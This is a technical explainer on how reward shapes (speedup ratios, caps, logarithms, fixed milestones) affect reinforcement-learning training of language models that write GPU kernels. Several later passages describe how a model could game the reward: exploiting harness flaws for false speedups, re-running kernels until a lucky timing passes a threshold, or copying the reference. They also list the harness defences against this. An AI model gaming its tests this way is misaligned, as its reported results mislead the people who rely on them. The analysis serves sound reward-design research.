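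Most tasks don't offer speedups like this. Zhang and colleagues found that, once the reference uses the chip's fast circuits for matrix multiplication, the speedups above 1× come mainly from element-by-element operations such as activations and losses. PyTorch often launches several kernels for these operations when one would do. In a task dominated by matrix multiplication, the reference already calls NVIDIA's tuned library, so even an excellent kernel might get a reward of only 1.2.

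The bias comes from the strength of the training update, since the model doesn't choose its tasks and so can't avoid the hard ones. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a hard task and four at an easy one, and on each task three attempts are ordinary and one is clearly better. The table shows the advantages when training normalises all eight rewards together, and when it normalises each task separately, as GRPO does.

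| Kernel | Speedup | Advantage, all eight together | Advantage, each task separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, three ordinary attempts | 0.9× | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Hard task, best attempt | 1.3× | −0.93 | 1.73 |
| Easy task, three ordinary attempts | 12× | 0.82 | −0.58 |
| Easy task, best attempt | 16× | 1.47 | 1.73 |

When rewards are pooled across tasks, training discourages the best kernel on the hard task and reinforces the mediocre ones on the easy task. Normalising each task separately removes the bias completely in this example, because subtracting each task's mean cancels differences in average speedup and dividing by its standard deviation cancels differences in spread. Kevin and CUDA-L1 both normalise within groups of attempts at the same task, so this bias is a much smaller problem for them than for a method that compares rewards across tasks.

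*CUDA Agent* uses PPO, which trains a value model to predict the expected reward for each task. Even a perfect value model would only subtract each task's average reward. In the example, it would predict 1 for the hard task and 13 for the easy one, so the best attempts would have advantages of 0.3 and 3, and the easy task's best attempt would still have ten times as much weight in the policy update. Large ratios also make the value model harder to train, because it minimises squared error. If it predicts 1 and the reward is 64, the squared error is 3969, compared with 1 for a reward of 2. *CUDA Agent* replaced the ratio with fixed reward levels, which did better in its own comparison.

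Normalising each task separately has drawbacks too. As with partial credit, a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. If the hard task's speedups were 1.00×, 1.00×, 1.00× and 1.01×, the last kernel would still get an advantage of 1.73, though the extra 1% could easily be noise. Normalising also doesn't help when the outlier is in the same group. Suppose that 14 of 16 attempts match the reference, one reaches 2× and one reaches 64×. The mean is 5, so the 2× kernel gets an advantage of −0.20, only slightly better than the −0.26 of the kernels that gained nothing, and training discourages it. That may be acceptable if the 64× is a real shortcut for the model to learn, but not if it is a timing error.

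### Mean, geometric mean and median

The last example goes wrong because the measure is an arithmetic mean of ratios. *KernelGenBench* (2026) illustrates the problem with two kernels, one at half the reference's speed and one at twice its speed. The arithmetic mean of 0.5× and 2× is 1.25×, which looks like an improvement even though the two changes cancel. The geometric mean, the square root of the two speedups' product, is 1×. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the speedups and converting back, and on a logarithmic scale a halving and a doubling are equally far from 1×.

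Timing noise also creates an apparent speedup where there is none. If a kernel runs exactly as fast as the reference, and the harness measures half its real time in half of the runs and double in the other half, its average speedup is 1.25×.

The choice of average matters much more when there is a large outlier. The table shows the effect of improving either the outlier or the four ordinary kernels in a set of five.

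| Speedups | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 64 | 13.7 | 2.30 | 1 |
| Outlier doubled: 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 128 | 26.5 | 2.64 | 1 |
| Other four up by half: 0.75, 1.5, 1.5, 3, 64 | 14.2 | 3.18 | 1.5 |

Doubling the outlier's speedup raises the arithmetic mean almost 30 times as much as improving the other four kernels. The geometric mean and the median both rise more with the broad improvement. *CudaForge* (2025), a system that improves kernels using feedback from the hardware, reports the median because it reflects typical behaviour, but the median doesn't register any gain that leaves the middle value unchanged. The geometric mean depends on every kernel, including incorrect ones, and a single failure scored as 0 would make it 0. Zhang and colleagues and *CUDA Agent* therefore compute the geometric mean over correct kernels only, and report the share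 of correct kernels separately.

In KernelBench, Ouyang and colleagues use fastₚ, the share of tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds a threshold *p*, instead of averaging speedups. When *p* is 1, kernels with speedups of 1.1× and 120× count the same.

A project can report its results using any of these measures, but reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is an arithmetic mean over attempts and tasks. If the reward is the plain speedup, the model is therefore trained to maximise the arithmetic mean speedup, the column of the table that the outlier affects most. The CudaPerf paper, *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), rescales the speedup partly to keep extreme outliers from dominating the reward. Its ratios are likely to be especially large because it divides the running time on a CPU by the kernel's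 time.

The arithmetic mean also favors approaches that rarely succeed but give a large speedup when they do. An approach that produces a 64× kernel once in 30 attempts and a wrong one otherwise earns 2.13 on average, more than an approach that produces a 2× kernel every time. This might suit someone who plans to generate hundreds of kernels and keep the fastest, provided that the 64× speedup is real. The average is just as high if the speedup comes from an exploit that the harness missed.

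## How do caps and logarithms change what a fast kernel earns?

With the reward capped at 3×, the dependable 2× kernel becomes the better choice. It still earns 2, while the 64× kernel that works once in 30 attempts now earns 0.1 on average. A base-2 logarithm also favors the 2× kernel. It turns 64× into 6 and 2× into 1, so the 64× kernel averages 0.2 and the 2× kernel earns 1.

Three projects have published rewards that use a cap, a logarithm or both. The rewards are similar for very fast kernels but differ a lot for kernels close to PyTorch's speed, where most generated kernels fall.

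### The speedup, capped at 3×

*Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* (2026), from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, uses the simplest design. The lab trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to write kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, first by fine-tuning it on working kernels for 500 synthetic PyTorch tasks, then by running GRPO with four kernels per task. A kernel earns a positive reward only if it compiles and passes the correctness check. The reward then grows with the speedup over PyTorch, up to 3×, the same cap that Dr. Kernel uses.

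The researchers added a second limit, which moves during training. They keep the last 100 rewards and clip any new reward more than 1.5 standard deviations from their mean, so that abnormal timings don't distort the reward signal. This limit can be much lower than 3×. Suppose the reward is just the capped speedup, and that 40 of the last 100 kernels failed and 60 matched PyTorch. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the limit is about 1.33. A kernel that really is twice as fast as PyTorch then earns 1.33, and so does one that really is three times as fast. The limit rises once fast kernels become common, but until then it removes most of the extra reward for the first ones the model finds.

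After reinforcement learning, the model's kernels were correct on 60% of KernelBench's multi-operation tasks, up from 13% after fine-tuning alone. About 60% of the correct kernels matched PyTorch's speed, and no kernel on any task was much faster. The 3× cap can't have held the model back much, because hardly any kernel came near it. According to the researchers, the model learned to fuse the fast operations around a convolution or matrix multiplication but left the slow operation to PyTorch, so most of the running time stayed the same. The moving limit may have contributed, but they report no run without it.

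### The logarithm, clipped at both ends

*Pearl* (2025), a reinforcement-learning system for automatic code optimisation, rewards the logarithm of the speedup for two reasons. Its agent transforms a program step by step, and the speedups of successive steps multiply, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent maximises the sum of its rewards. If one step makes the program 2× as fast and the next makes it 3× as fast again, the total speedup is 6×, but the two speedups add up to 5. Their logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total, because log 2 + log 3 = log 6. Logarithms also shrink very high values, which can otherwise make training unstable.

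Only the second reason applies to most kernel-writing projects. They time each finished kernel against a fixed reference, not the previous version, so there are no successive speedups to multiply.

The CudaPerf paper, *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, relies on that second reason. The project trains Qwen3-32B to turn sequential C programs and PyTorch programs into CUDA. A kernel that compiles and passes every test gets

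speed term = log₂(CPU time / GPU time), limited to the range from −0.5 to 4

The lower limit corresponds to a speedup of about 0.71× and the upper limit to 16×. Separate penalties cover everything else:

- −3 if the kernel doesn't compile
- −2 times the share of tests it fails, if it compiles but fails some
- −0.5 times the coefficient of variation of its running times (their standard deviation divided by their mean), if it passes every test

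The last penalty is small. A kernel whose running times vary by 10% loses 0.05, about as much as it would lose by being 3.5% slower.

CudaPerf's lower limit avoids a problem with KernelPro's ln(speedup), which can score a slow correct kernel below a wrong one. In CudaPerf, a correct kernel gets at worst −0.5 before the small variance penalty, and a kernel that fails every test gets −2. But CudaPerf also gives partial credit for passing some tests, so a kernel that passes four of five gets −0.4, more than a correct kernel gets at 0.71× or slower. The harness runs at least five tests per program, so this can happen, and training would then push the model toward the nearly correct kernel instead of the slow correct one.

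The upper limit of 16× is less generous than it sounds because the reference is a program running on a CPU. On CudaPerf's own C tasks, the trained model reached a geometric mean speedup of 11.02×, an average log₂ of about 3.5. Unless the speedups are all close to that mean, a fair number of kernels probably exceed 16× and get no extra reward for the excess. The reference for the PyTorch tasks may not be a CPU program, because the paper lists Kevin at 1.10× on KernelBench, the figure that Baronio and colleagues measured against PyTorch on a GPU.

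CudaPerf also adds a score for the structure of the code. A small neural network looks at features such as the number of threads per block and whether neighbouring threads read neighbouring memory addresses. The researchers trained it on several kernels for each program, teaching it to rank the fastest quarter above the slowest quarter. To measure what this adds, they trained with each part of the reward alone:

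| Reward | KernelBench | CudaPerf's C tasks | BabelTower (C tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 76% correct, 3.7× | 75%, 6.9× | 81%, 4.6× |
| Execution only | 84%, 4.3× | 81%, 9.3× | 87%, 6.1× |
| Both | 93%, 6.41× | 89%, 11.02× | 94%, 9.02× |

None of these runs removes the logarithm or the clip, so the ablation gives no evidence about either. Kernels at 20× and 60× both get a speed term of 4, but the structural score has no fixed limit and may still separate them, which could let a model keep improving beyond the clip. However, the structural score rewards code for resembling fast code, whether or not the code is fast.

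### The squared logarithm, capped at 4×

*AMDKernelVault* pays 0.4 for a kernel that compiles and another 1.0 if it is correct. A correct kernel that runs at 1× or faster also gets

speed term = min(0.375 × (log₂ speedup)², 1.5)

The speed term reaches its cap of 1.5 at a 4× speedup, because log₂ 4 = 2 and 0.375 × 2² = 1.5. The largest possible reward is 2.9. Without the restriction to speedups of at least 1×, a kernel at half the reference's speed would earn as much as one at twice its speed, because squaring removes the minus sign from the logarithm.

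AMD's researchers illustrate the reward with a Triton kernel for cross-attention, part of a Transformer. The model's first attempt compiled but produced invalid numbers, and earned 0.4. The second was correct and achieved a 2.17× speedup, earning 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.47 = 1.87.

In Triton training the model gets three turns per kernel, with the second turn's reward multiplied by 0.6 and the third's by 0.36. In another of the researchers' examples, a Transformer decoder layer, the first attempt didn't compile, the second compiled but was wrong, and the third ran at 9.13×. The three turns earn 0 + 0.24 + 1.04 = 1.28, less than the 1.4 that a correct kernel at PyTorch's speed earns on the first turn alone. Without the cap they would earn about 2.12, so the cap reverses which of the two outcomes gets the higher reward.

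### What each speedup earns

The table shows only the speed terms, without bonuses or penalties. The columns have different scales, so comparisons are useful only within a column.

| Speedup | Plain ratio | 3× cap | Clipped log₂ | Capped squared log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.0× | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1× | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| 1.4× | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
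| 2× | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.375 |
| 4× | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 18× | 18.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| 64× | 64.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |

The plain ratio and the logarithm differ more in their slopes than in their totals. Under the plain ratio, making a kernel 1% faster adds 0.01 to the reward at 1× and 0.04 at 4×. Under the logarithm, it adds about 0.014 at any speed between the two limits, so going from 1× to 2× adds as much reward as going from 8× to 16×.

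Under the squared logarithm, the same 1% gain in speed adds almost nothing to the reward at 1×, about 0.011 at 2× and about 0.022 just below 4×. Above 4×, it adds nothing because of the cap. The first doubling earns 0.375 and the second earns 1.125, three times as much. A 1.41× kernel, which is half a doubling, earns 0.094, and a 4× kernel earns 16 times that. Under an ordinary logarithm, the 4× kernel would earn only four times as much as the 1.41× kernel.

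AMD's researchers deliberately kept the reward nearly flat near 1× because they wanted to reward real speedups without letting timing jitter outweigh correctness. A 10% timing error at 1× adds only 0.007 to a reward of 1.4, but so does a real 10% gain. Even an excellent matrix-multiplication kernel, at perhaps 1.2×, would earn only 0.026 extra.

With large timing errors, however, the squared logarithm does worse than the alternatives. Take a kernel that runs exactly as fast as the reference but that the harness measures at 0.5× half the time and at 2× the other half. An ordinary logarithm averages −1 and 1 to get 0, which is correct. CudaPerf's lower limit raises the −1 to −0.5 and leaves the 1 alone, so the average is 0.25, the reward for a real 1.19× kernel. The squared logarithm gives the slow readings a reward of 0, so the average is 0.19, the reward for a real 1.6× kernel. If both readings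 turn up among the five timing runs, CudaPerf's variance penalty subtracts roughly 0.3.

Below 1×, the reward in the two logarithmic designs no longer depends on speed. AMDKernelVault's formula gives a correct kernel 1.4 at both 0.1× and 0.9×, and CudaPerf's gives −0.5 at both 0.1× and 0.7×. The model therefore gets no reward for making a slow kernel less slow, which is often the first step towards a fast one. This may matter more in practice than the upper cap, since almost half of the correct kernels in KernelBenchX are below 1×. The reward capped at 3× still rises with speed in this range, but only by 0.1 when a kernel goes from 0.1× to 0.2×. A logarithm with no lower limit would reward that doubling as much as any other.

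Logarithms make tasks more comparable. The earlier example had a hard task (1.3× against 0.9×) and an easy one (16× against 12×). With CudaPerf's logarithm, the best attempt leads by 0.53 on the hard task and 0.42 on the easy one, compared with 0.4 and 4 under the plain ratio. Having leads of similar size matters for methods such as PPO that don't rescale rewards within each task. With a cap at 3× or 4×, the lead on the easy task is zero.

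### How much risk is worth taking

The designs also assign different rewards to failures, so a fair comparison must include the whole reward. Suppose again that the model can write a safe 1× kernel or attempt a faster one, and that a failed attempt compiles but gives wrong output on every test. The table shows how often the attempt must succeed to match the safe kernel's average reward. The 3× cap is shown with no correctness bonus.

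| Design | Attempt at 1.4× | 2× | 4× | 64× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin's score (0.3 + speedup) | 76% | 57% | 30% | 2% |
| 3× cap | 71% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Clipped log₂ with CudaPerf's penalties | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Capped squared log with AMDKernelVault's bonuses | 92% | 73% | 40% | 40% |

Under Kevin's score, trying for a 64× speedup is worthwhile even if it fails 49 times out of 50. All three transforms remove this incentive to gamble by capping the reward for any speedup at a fixed amount.

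Under AMDKernelVault's reward, an attempt at a 1.4× speedup must succeed 92% of the time to match the expected reward of a safe, correct kernel, because it risks the 1.0 for correctness to gain an extra 0.09. An attempt at 4× needs to succeed only 40% of the time. The formula therefore discourages small optimisations that carry more than a slight risk and encourages large ones, up to the cap. This suits tasks where 4× is possible, but where the best possible kernel runs at 1.3×, the model earns most by writing a safe one.

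### Does the shape of the reward matter in practice?

None of the three projects reports results for the same training run with and without its cap or logarithm. The nearest thing is the reward-sensitivity analysis in *AMDKernelVault*, which covers four design choices in Triton training. It is qualitative. For each choice, the researchers give a rating and one observed effect:

- **Partial credit for compiling:** high sensitivity. It raised the share of attempts that gave a usable training signal from near zero to about 44%.
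- **Not dividing advantages by the standard deviation:** critical. Advantages were about 0.5, compared with about 10⁻⁸ when training collapsed.
- **A compile credit of 0.2 or 0.4:** low to medium. The model learned with both, and 0.4 gave a denser signal early on.
- **The cap on the speed term:** low. It kept late training stable when noisy timings gave speedups above 15×.

The researchers take the last rating to mean that the exact value of the cap matters little. They don't list the other values they tried or the resulting scores, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. Their numerical ablations test other parts of the system. On TritonBench-G, a set of 184 Triton tasks, the full system solved 33.2%, compared with 20.1% when the model had one turn instead of three and 8.5% without fine-tuning first.

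The squared logarithm probably needs a cap, though where to set it is a separate question. Without one, a false speedup reading of 15× would add 5.7 to the reward, almost twice the largest total the design allows.

The low sensitivity to the cap's value is plausible because few kernels reach the cap. The trained model's correct kernels on TritonBench-G average 1.46×, and a kernel at that speed gets a speed term of 0.11. The paper also reports that when a batch contains only easy tasks, the successful attempts all earn about 1.4, so speed adds almost nothing. The model therefore mostly learned to write correct kernels. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct kernels from 10.3% to 33.2% and their average speedup from 1.19× to 1.46×. The two averages cover different sets of kernels, so part of the gain in speed may come from the newly solved tasks.

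Evidence from outside GPU programming suggests that how a project converts running time into reward matters less than how well it measures running time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on competitive-programming problems, where they could compare speeds against a range of correct human solutions. Their strict measure is the share of generated solutions that are correct and at least as fast as the 30th percentile of the human ones, counting from the fastest. Adding a reward for shorter running time to the usual correctness reward raised this share by only 0.6 percentage points, whichever way they mapped running times onto the reward's range.

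The problem was the timings, because the original tests ran for 0.088 seconds on average and errors of a few hundredths of a second could decide which solution looked faster. When Chambon and colleagues timed solutions on the same machines that ran the training, the same code's ranking against human solutions shifted by 41 percentage points on average. They wrote larger tests, moved the timing to isolated machines, and tried many ways of including time in the reward, such as ranking each solution against the human ones. With the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 30.9% on the strict measure, compared with 13.7% when the reward covered only correctness.

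These were ordinary programs, and GPU kernels could behave differently. But KernelBench has the same weakness because it times kernels on small inputs, and a logarithm can't recover a speed difference that the timing didn't measure.

### Real gains beyond the cap

Real improvements beyond a cap earn no extra reward. Four of the five example kernels that AMD's researchers present run faster than 4×, at 4.22×, 5.18×, 6.79× and 9.13×, and all four get the maximum speed term. A model that has found the 4.22× version of a kernel would get no more reward for finding one twice as fast. The small savings that took CUDA-L1's fastest kernel from 29.2× to 120.9× would also earn no extra reward under any of the three designs.

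AMD's researchers reply that typical speedups during training are well below the cap, which they describe as a conservative guard for stability and not a tuned setting. Their five examples don't contradict this, because the researchers chose them from medium-to-hard tasks that the model eventually solved. *Dr. Kernel* defends its 3× limit in a similar way. The defence is reasonable for current models but gets weaker as they improve, since a cap that rarely affects rewards when kernels average a 1.46× speedup would affect them constantly if the average were 4×. A project could raise the cap as its model improves, but that would let larger timing errors back in.

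CudaPerf's argument that a few extreme speedups would otherwise dominate the reward doesn't depend on weak models. A cap greatly reduces this dominance. If each of CUDA-L1's ten fastest kernels counted as 3×, they would make up 6% or 7% of the summed speedup over all its tasks instead of 43%.

DeepMind was already limiting rewards in this way in the 2010s, when it trained its deep Q-network on dozens of Atari games whose scores differ by orders of magnitude. To use the same training settings for every game, the researchers counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but both became 1. The agent was therefore learning to maximise the number of times it scored rather than its total score. The researchers acknowledged that the agent couldn't tell large rewards from small ones and that this might hurt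 its play.

A cap on speedup is milder because it removes reward differences only above the limit, but it still changes the objective. When the reward is the plain speedup ratio, one very fast kernel can make up for many slow ones, whereas a model trained under a 3× cap earns the most by writing moderately fast kernels for as many tasks as possible. That may well be the better objective for training a generally useful kernel writer.

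A fixed cap also fits some tasks badly. In a task with a wasteful reference, almost any sensible kernel passes 4×, while in one dominated by matrix multiplication no kernel may ever reach 1.5×. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, set the cap separately for each task, at the running time of an expert's implementation. They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six languages, one of them CUDA, each with a plain baseline and an expert reference. The main part of the reward for a correct program is

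share of the gap closed = (baseline's time − program's time) / (baseline's time − expert's time), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the expert's version is only 1.2× as fast as the baseline, a 1.1× program closes 55% of the gap between their runtimes, whereas AMDKernelVault's formula would give that program almost nothing. If the expert's version is 64× as fast, a 2× program closes 51% of the gap and a 16× program closes 95%. Matching the expert adds a bonus of 0.10, and beating the expert earns nothing more.

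This design needs an expert implementation for every task. Jing and colleagues tried using programs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead and found them useful but less stable. The reward is also sensitive to timing noise when the expert is barely faster than the baseline. If the gap is 2% of the running time, a 1% timing error changes the reward by half of its full range. Jing and colleagues time each program only once during training.

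Training raised the share of correct programs on the test tasks from 11.1% to 54.6%. It also raised the average share of the gap closed from 8.1% to 38.6%, counting wrong programs as zero. Correct programs alone closed about 73% of the gap on average before training (8.1/11.1) and 71% after it (38.6/54.6), so most of the gain came from writing more correct programs. The correct programs may still have become faster, since the newly solved tasks are probably harder, but these averages can't show it.

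## Is it better to pay for passing speed milestones?

*CUDA Agent*, from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, replaces the speed ratio with a few fixed rewards. Each kernel is timed against two versions of the PyTorch reference. One uses eager mode, in which PyTorch runs operations one at a time as the Python code reaches them. The other uses torch.compile, PyTorch's built-in compiler, which can fuse operations and is usually faster.

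| Kernel | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the correctness check | −1 |
| Correct | 1 |
| Correct, and takes more than 5% less time than eager mode | 2 |
| Correct, and takes more than 5% less time than both eager mode and torch.compile | 3 |

If eager mode takes 10 milliseconds and torch.compile takes 8, a correct kernel earns a reward of 2 for finishing in under 9.5 milliseconds and 3 for finishing in under 7.6. Each threshold is 5% below the baseline's time, which is a speedup of about 1.053×. A kernel that beats torch.compile but not eager mode earns only 1, which can happen on tasks where compiling makes the program slower.

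The model, Seed1.6, has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time. It works as an agent, editing files and running scripts that compile, check and time the code, for up to 150 turns per task in training. It receives a single reward at the end of each task.

### Why the researchers dropped the ratio

The paper argues that the plain speedup is distorted by outliers and favours easy kernels, and that clear targets suit training better than noisy ratios of running times. Jing and colleagues similarly argue that rewards based on raw performance work when the tasks are specialised and comparable but become unstable when the tasks differ in running time and room for improvement.

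Three of CUDA Agent's kernels show that a larger speedup doesn't always take more work. On the diagonal-matrix task, the model scaled the rows directly and ran 73.31× as fast as torch.compile. On a task that multiplies two matrices and then sums each row of the result, it summed the weights first, which replaces the matrix multiplication with a much smaller one, and reached 24.04×. On a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, it folded the normalisation layers into the convolutions, merged each convolution with the steps after it, and fused the final addition with its ReLU, reaching 3.59×. A reward proportional to speedup would give the first kernel 20 times as much as the third, which took the most work, while the milestones give each kernel a reward of 3.

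Fixed levels also help PPO's value model. When every reward lies between −1 and 3, a prediction in that range can't be off by more than 4.

### What happened when they put the ratio back

To test the milestones, the researchers also trained a model without them. Its reward was torch.compile's time divided by the kernel's time if the kernel was correct, and −1 if it was wrong. They evaluated both models on KernelBench's 250 tasks, none of which they had used for training.

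| | Correct | Faster than eager mode | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup over eager mode | Speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 74.0% | 43.6% | 27.2% | 0.95× | 0.69× |
| Trained with the plain ratio | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.70× | 1.25× |
| Trained with milestones | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.60× | 2.11× |

The speedups are geometric means over correct kernels. The number of tasks solved correctly differed by only five between the two models, but the milestone-trained model beat torch.compile on 242 tasks and the ratio-trained model on 151.

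The ratio-trained model beat eager mode on 226 tasks, but on 75 of them its kernel was no faster than torch.compile. The milestone-trained model had only four such tasks. If a kernel matches torch.compile, making it 6% faster raises the plain ratio reward by 0.06 and the milestone reward by 1.

The milestone-trained model reached an average of 2.11× even though its reward stops rising at 1.053×. One likely reason is that optimisations come in large steps. Fusing three kernels into one can double the speed, so a model that learns to beat torch.compile reliably will often beat it by far more than 5%. The model's instructions put the benefit of changes such as fusion at over 50%, call 5% a minimum and tell the model to keep pushing for the best possible performance. The evaluation also takes the fastest kernel from each attempt of up to 200 turns, so trying several versions can raise the score.

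### How far to trust the comparison

A gap of 91 tasks out of 250 is too large to put down to the choice of test tasks, but the paper's results can't rule out luck in training, because there is only one per reward, with no repeated runs or error bars. This model was also hard to train. The researchers' first attempt at reinforcement learning collapsed after 17 steps, and they fixed it by preparing both the model and the value model on example attempts beforehand. Leaving out either preparation reduced the share of kernels faster than torch.compile to about 50%, a bigger drop than from changing the reward. They don't report that the ratio run collapsed, but a second run with each reward would have shown how much of the gap comes from the reward.

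The timings vary by more than the 5% margin. Dividing a model's speedup over eager mode by its speedup over torch.compile gives the speedup of torch.compile over eager mode, which shouldn't depend on who wrote the kernels. Yet it is 1.36× for the ratio-trained model, 1.23× for the milestone-trained one and 1.49× for the one without a prepared value model. All three solved at least 96.8% of the tasks, so differences in which tasks they solved can hardly explain the spread. It may arise because the evaluation picks each attempt's kernel by its highest measured speedup over torch.compile, which would favour moments when torch.compile happened to run slowly. The milestone-trained model's kernels are still 1.69 times as fast as the ratio-trained model's when measured against torch.compile, and 1.53 times as fast when measured against eager mode.

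A harder problem is that the comparison changes several things at once:

- The milestones count both eager mode and torch.compile, whereas the ratio counts only torch.compile.
- A very slow correct kernel earns 1 under the milestones and almost 0 under the ratio, so correctness is worth about twice as much relative to failure.
- The milestones have an upper limit and the ratio has none.

Any of these could be responsible for the improvement. The researchers tried neither a capped ratio nor a logarithm, so their result counts against the unlimited ratio but doesn't establish that steps work better than a smooth reward with a limit, such as the one in *AMDKernelVault*. Comparing finished systems doesn't help. The CudaPerf paper, *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, uses a clipped logarithm and reports 7% better correctness on KernelBench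 than CUDA Agent. But CUDA Agent's own paper reports 98.8%, and a 7% lead over that would exceed 100%, so the two projects can't have tested CUDA Agent in the same way.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of milestone and logarithmic rewards used ordinary programs. Chambon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their larger tests. With a reward for correctness alone, 9.3% of its solutions met their strict measure, the 30th percentile of human speeds. Adding a reward based on running time raised this share to 10.9% with a linear scale and 11.1% with a logarithmic one, but reduced the share of correct solutions from 46.9% to about 43%. Rewarding solutions for ranking in the fastest 30% raised the share meeting the strict measure to 19.1% without reducing correctness.

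This favours thresholds, with some reservations. The reward and the test used much the same threshold, so the model trained for what the researchers measured. The threshold run also seems to have had a more stable training recipe than the running-time rewards. Finally, Chambon and colleagues set each threshold from human solutions to the same problem, so it was always achievable, whereas CUDA Agent uses the same 5% margin whether the reference is wasteful or nearly optimal.

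Thresholds can also hinder learning early in training, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts at one problem if they all get the same reward. Chambon and colleagues found that with pass-or-fail speed rewards, this could initially happen in 40–50% of groups. Four reward levels make it less likely than two.

### What the model gains at each edge

Once a kernel beats both baselines by more than 5%, further speed earns no extra reward. A model with a correct 1.06× kernel can only lose by attempting something more ambitious, since a faster kernel still earns 3 and a broken one earns −1. The risk is modest in practice, because an agent can check its new version and keep the old one if the new one fails. But the model gets no reward for following the instructions to keep optimising, and a training run longer than CUDA Agent's 150 steps might teach it to stop as soon as it passes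 the second threshold. As more attempts earn 3, the value model also learns to predict 3, and the advantages shrink towards zero however much the kernels differ in speed.

The reward is also flat below the first threshold, so a correct kernel earns 1 whether it runs at a tenth of eager mode's speed or at the same speed.

Near a milestone, a tiny difference in runtime can change the reward by a full point. If torch.compile takes 8 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 7.61 milliseconds earns 2 and one that takes 7.59 earns 3. A small false speedup can therefore add as much reward as a large one. Suppose a kernel really matches torch.compile, comfortably beats eager mode, and gains a false speedup from a flaw in the harness. Under the plain ratio, a false 1.06× adds 0.06 and a false 18× adds 17. Under CudaPerf's logarithm, they add 0.08 and 4. Under the milestones, both add 1. On a task where torch.compile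 is no faster than eager mode, the same false 6% raises the reward from 1 to 3.

A small exploit is probably easier to stumble on than a large one, and harder to notice. Some small gains aren't clearly exploits. CUDA Agent instructs the model to use NVIDIA's own library for matrix multiplication, which PyTorch also calls, so a plain matrix-multiplication kernel should run about as fast as the reference. The instructions also suggest TF32, which is off in KernelBench's references. Unless the baselines use TF32 too, enabling it could get such a kernel past both thresholds and earn the full reward of 3.

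Milestones also change the reward for copying the reference. A kernel that wraps the reference in torch.compile would beat eager mode by more than 5% on most tasks and earn 2, while a copy of the eager version would earn 1. Neither can earn 3 without a timing error.

### Timing noise near a threshold

Timing errors can also push a kernel past a milestone. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable timings are on the NVIDIA H20, the chip CUDA Agent used, in *KREX*. Their system lets several kernel-writing agents share a GPU. For kernels that take more than a millisecond, between 93.6% and 97.1% of timings fell within 5% of a reference run, depending on the set-up. The other 3–6% were off by more than CUDA Agent's 5% margin. Timings were much less stable for kernels that take under 0.1 milliseconds. Even when these kernels had the GPU to themselves, one in twenty repeat timings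 was at least 12.1% slower than the first.

Other projects see errors of a similar size. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on edge devices, counts timings as stable if their typical spread is no more than 5%. In *KernelBrain* (2026), a search system for GPU kernels, a kernel's 95th-percentile runtime is 0.4% to 13.5% longer than its median, depending on the kernel and the input size. *KernelBrain* concludes that this variation can change the ranking of kernels with similar speeds. Averaging over many runs, as CUDA Agent does, shrinks random errors, but it can't remove a drift in the chip's speed between timing the baseline and timing the kernel.

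The table shows how measurement noise affects the step from 2 to 3, assuming that the kernel is comfortably faster than eager mode and that errors in the measured time saving are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 or 5 percentage points.

| True time saved against torch.compile | Average reward, 2-point noise | Average reward, 5-point noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.01 | 2.16 |
| 3% | 2.16 | 2.34 |
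| 5% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 7% | 2.84 | 2.66 |
| 10% | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

On average, noise turns the step into a slope, which helps somewhat because a kernel that saves 3% now tends to earn more than one that saves nothing. But with 5-point noise, a kernel that only ties with torch.compile still earns 3 about one time in six, and training then reinforces it as though it had beaten torch.compile.

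Timing noise doesn't affect a milestone reward when the speedup is far from a threshold. A 10% timing error on a 64× kernel changes a plain ratio by more than 6 but leaves the milestone reward at 3. The researchers also kept only training tasks that take between 1 and 100 milliseconds in eager mode, which suits milestone rewards well. A kernel close to a threshold takes about as long as its baseline, so it usually falls in the range where Feng and colleagues found timings fairly repeatable. Kernels that run in under 0.1 milliseconds, where timing is unreliable, are mostly so fast that timing errors can't change their reward.

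The agent can also see its timings while it works. If the final reward reused the best timing from the attempt, the model could keep re-running a kernel that only ties with torch.compile until a lucky reading passed the milestone. Basing the reward on a new timing of the finished kernel would prevent this. Another safeguard, from *EdgeKernelBench*, is to run the kernel and baseline in balanced order and take the median of the paired speedups, so that a drift in the chip's speed affects both. A wider margin would also help, but it would ignore more small, real gains.

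### The harness was protected as well

The comparison between the two rewards measured how good the final kernels were. The researchers didn't count how often either model tried to cheat or succeeded, and they trained both in an environment with defences of its own:

- File permissions stop the agent from editing the scripts that check and time its kernels.
- The harness blocks calls to PyTorch's functional operators.
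- It checks each kernel on five random inputs.
- It synchronises the GPU before reading the clock, warms up, and averages repeated runs.
- The agent has no web search.

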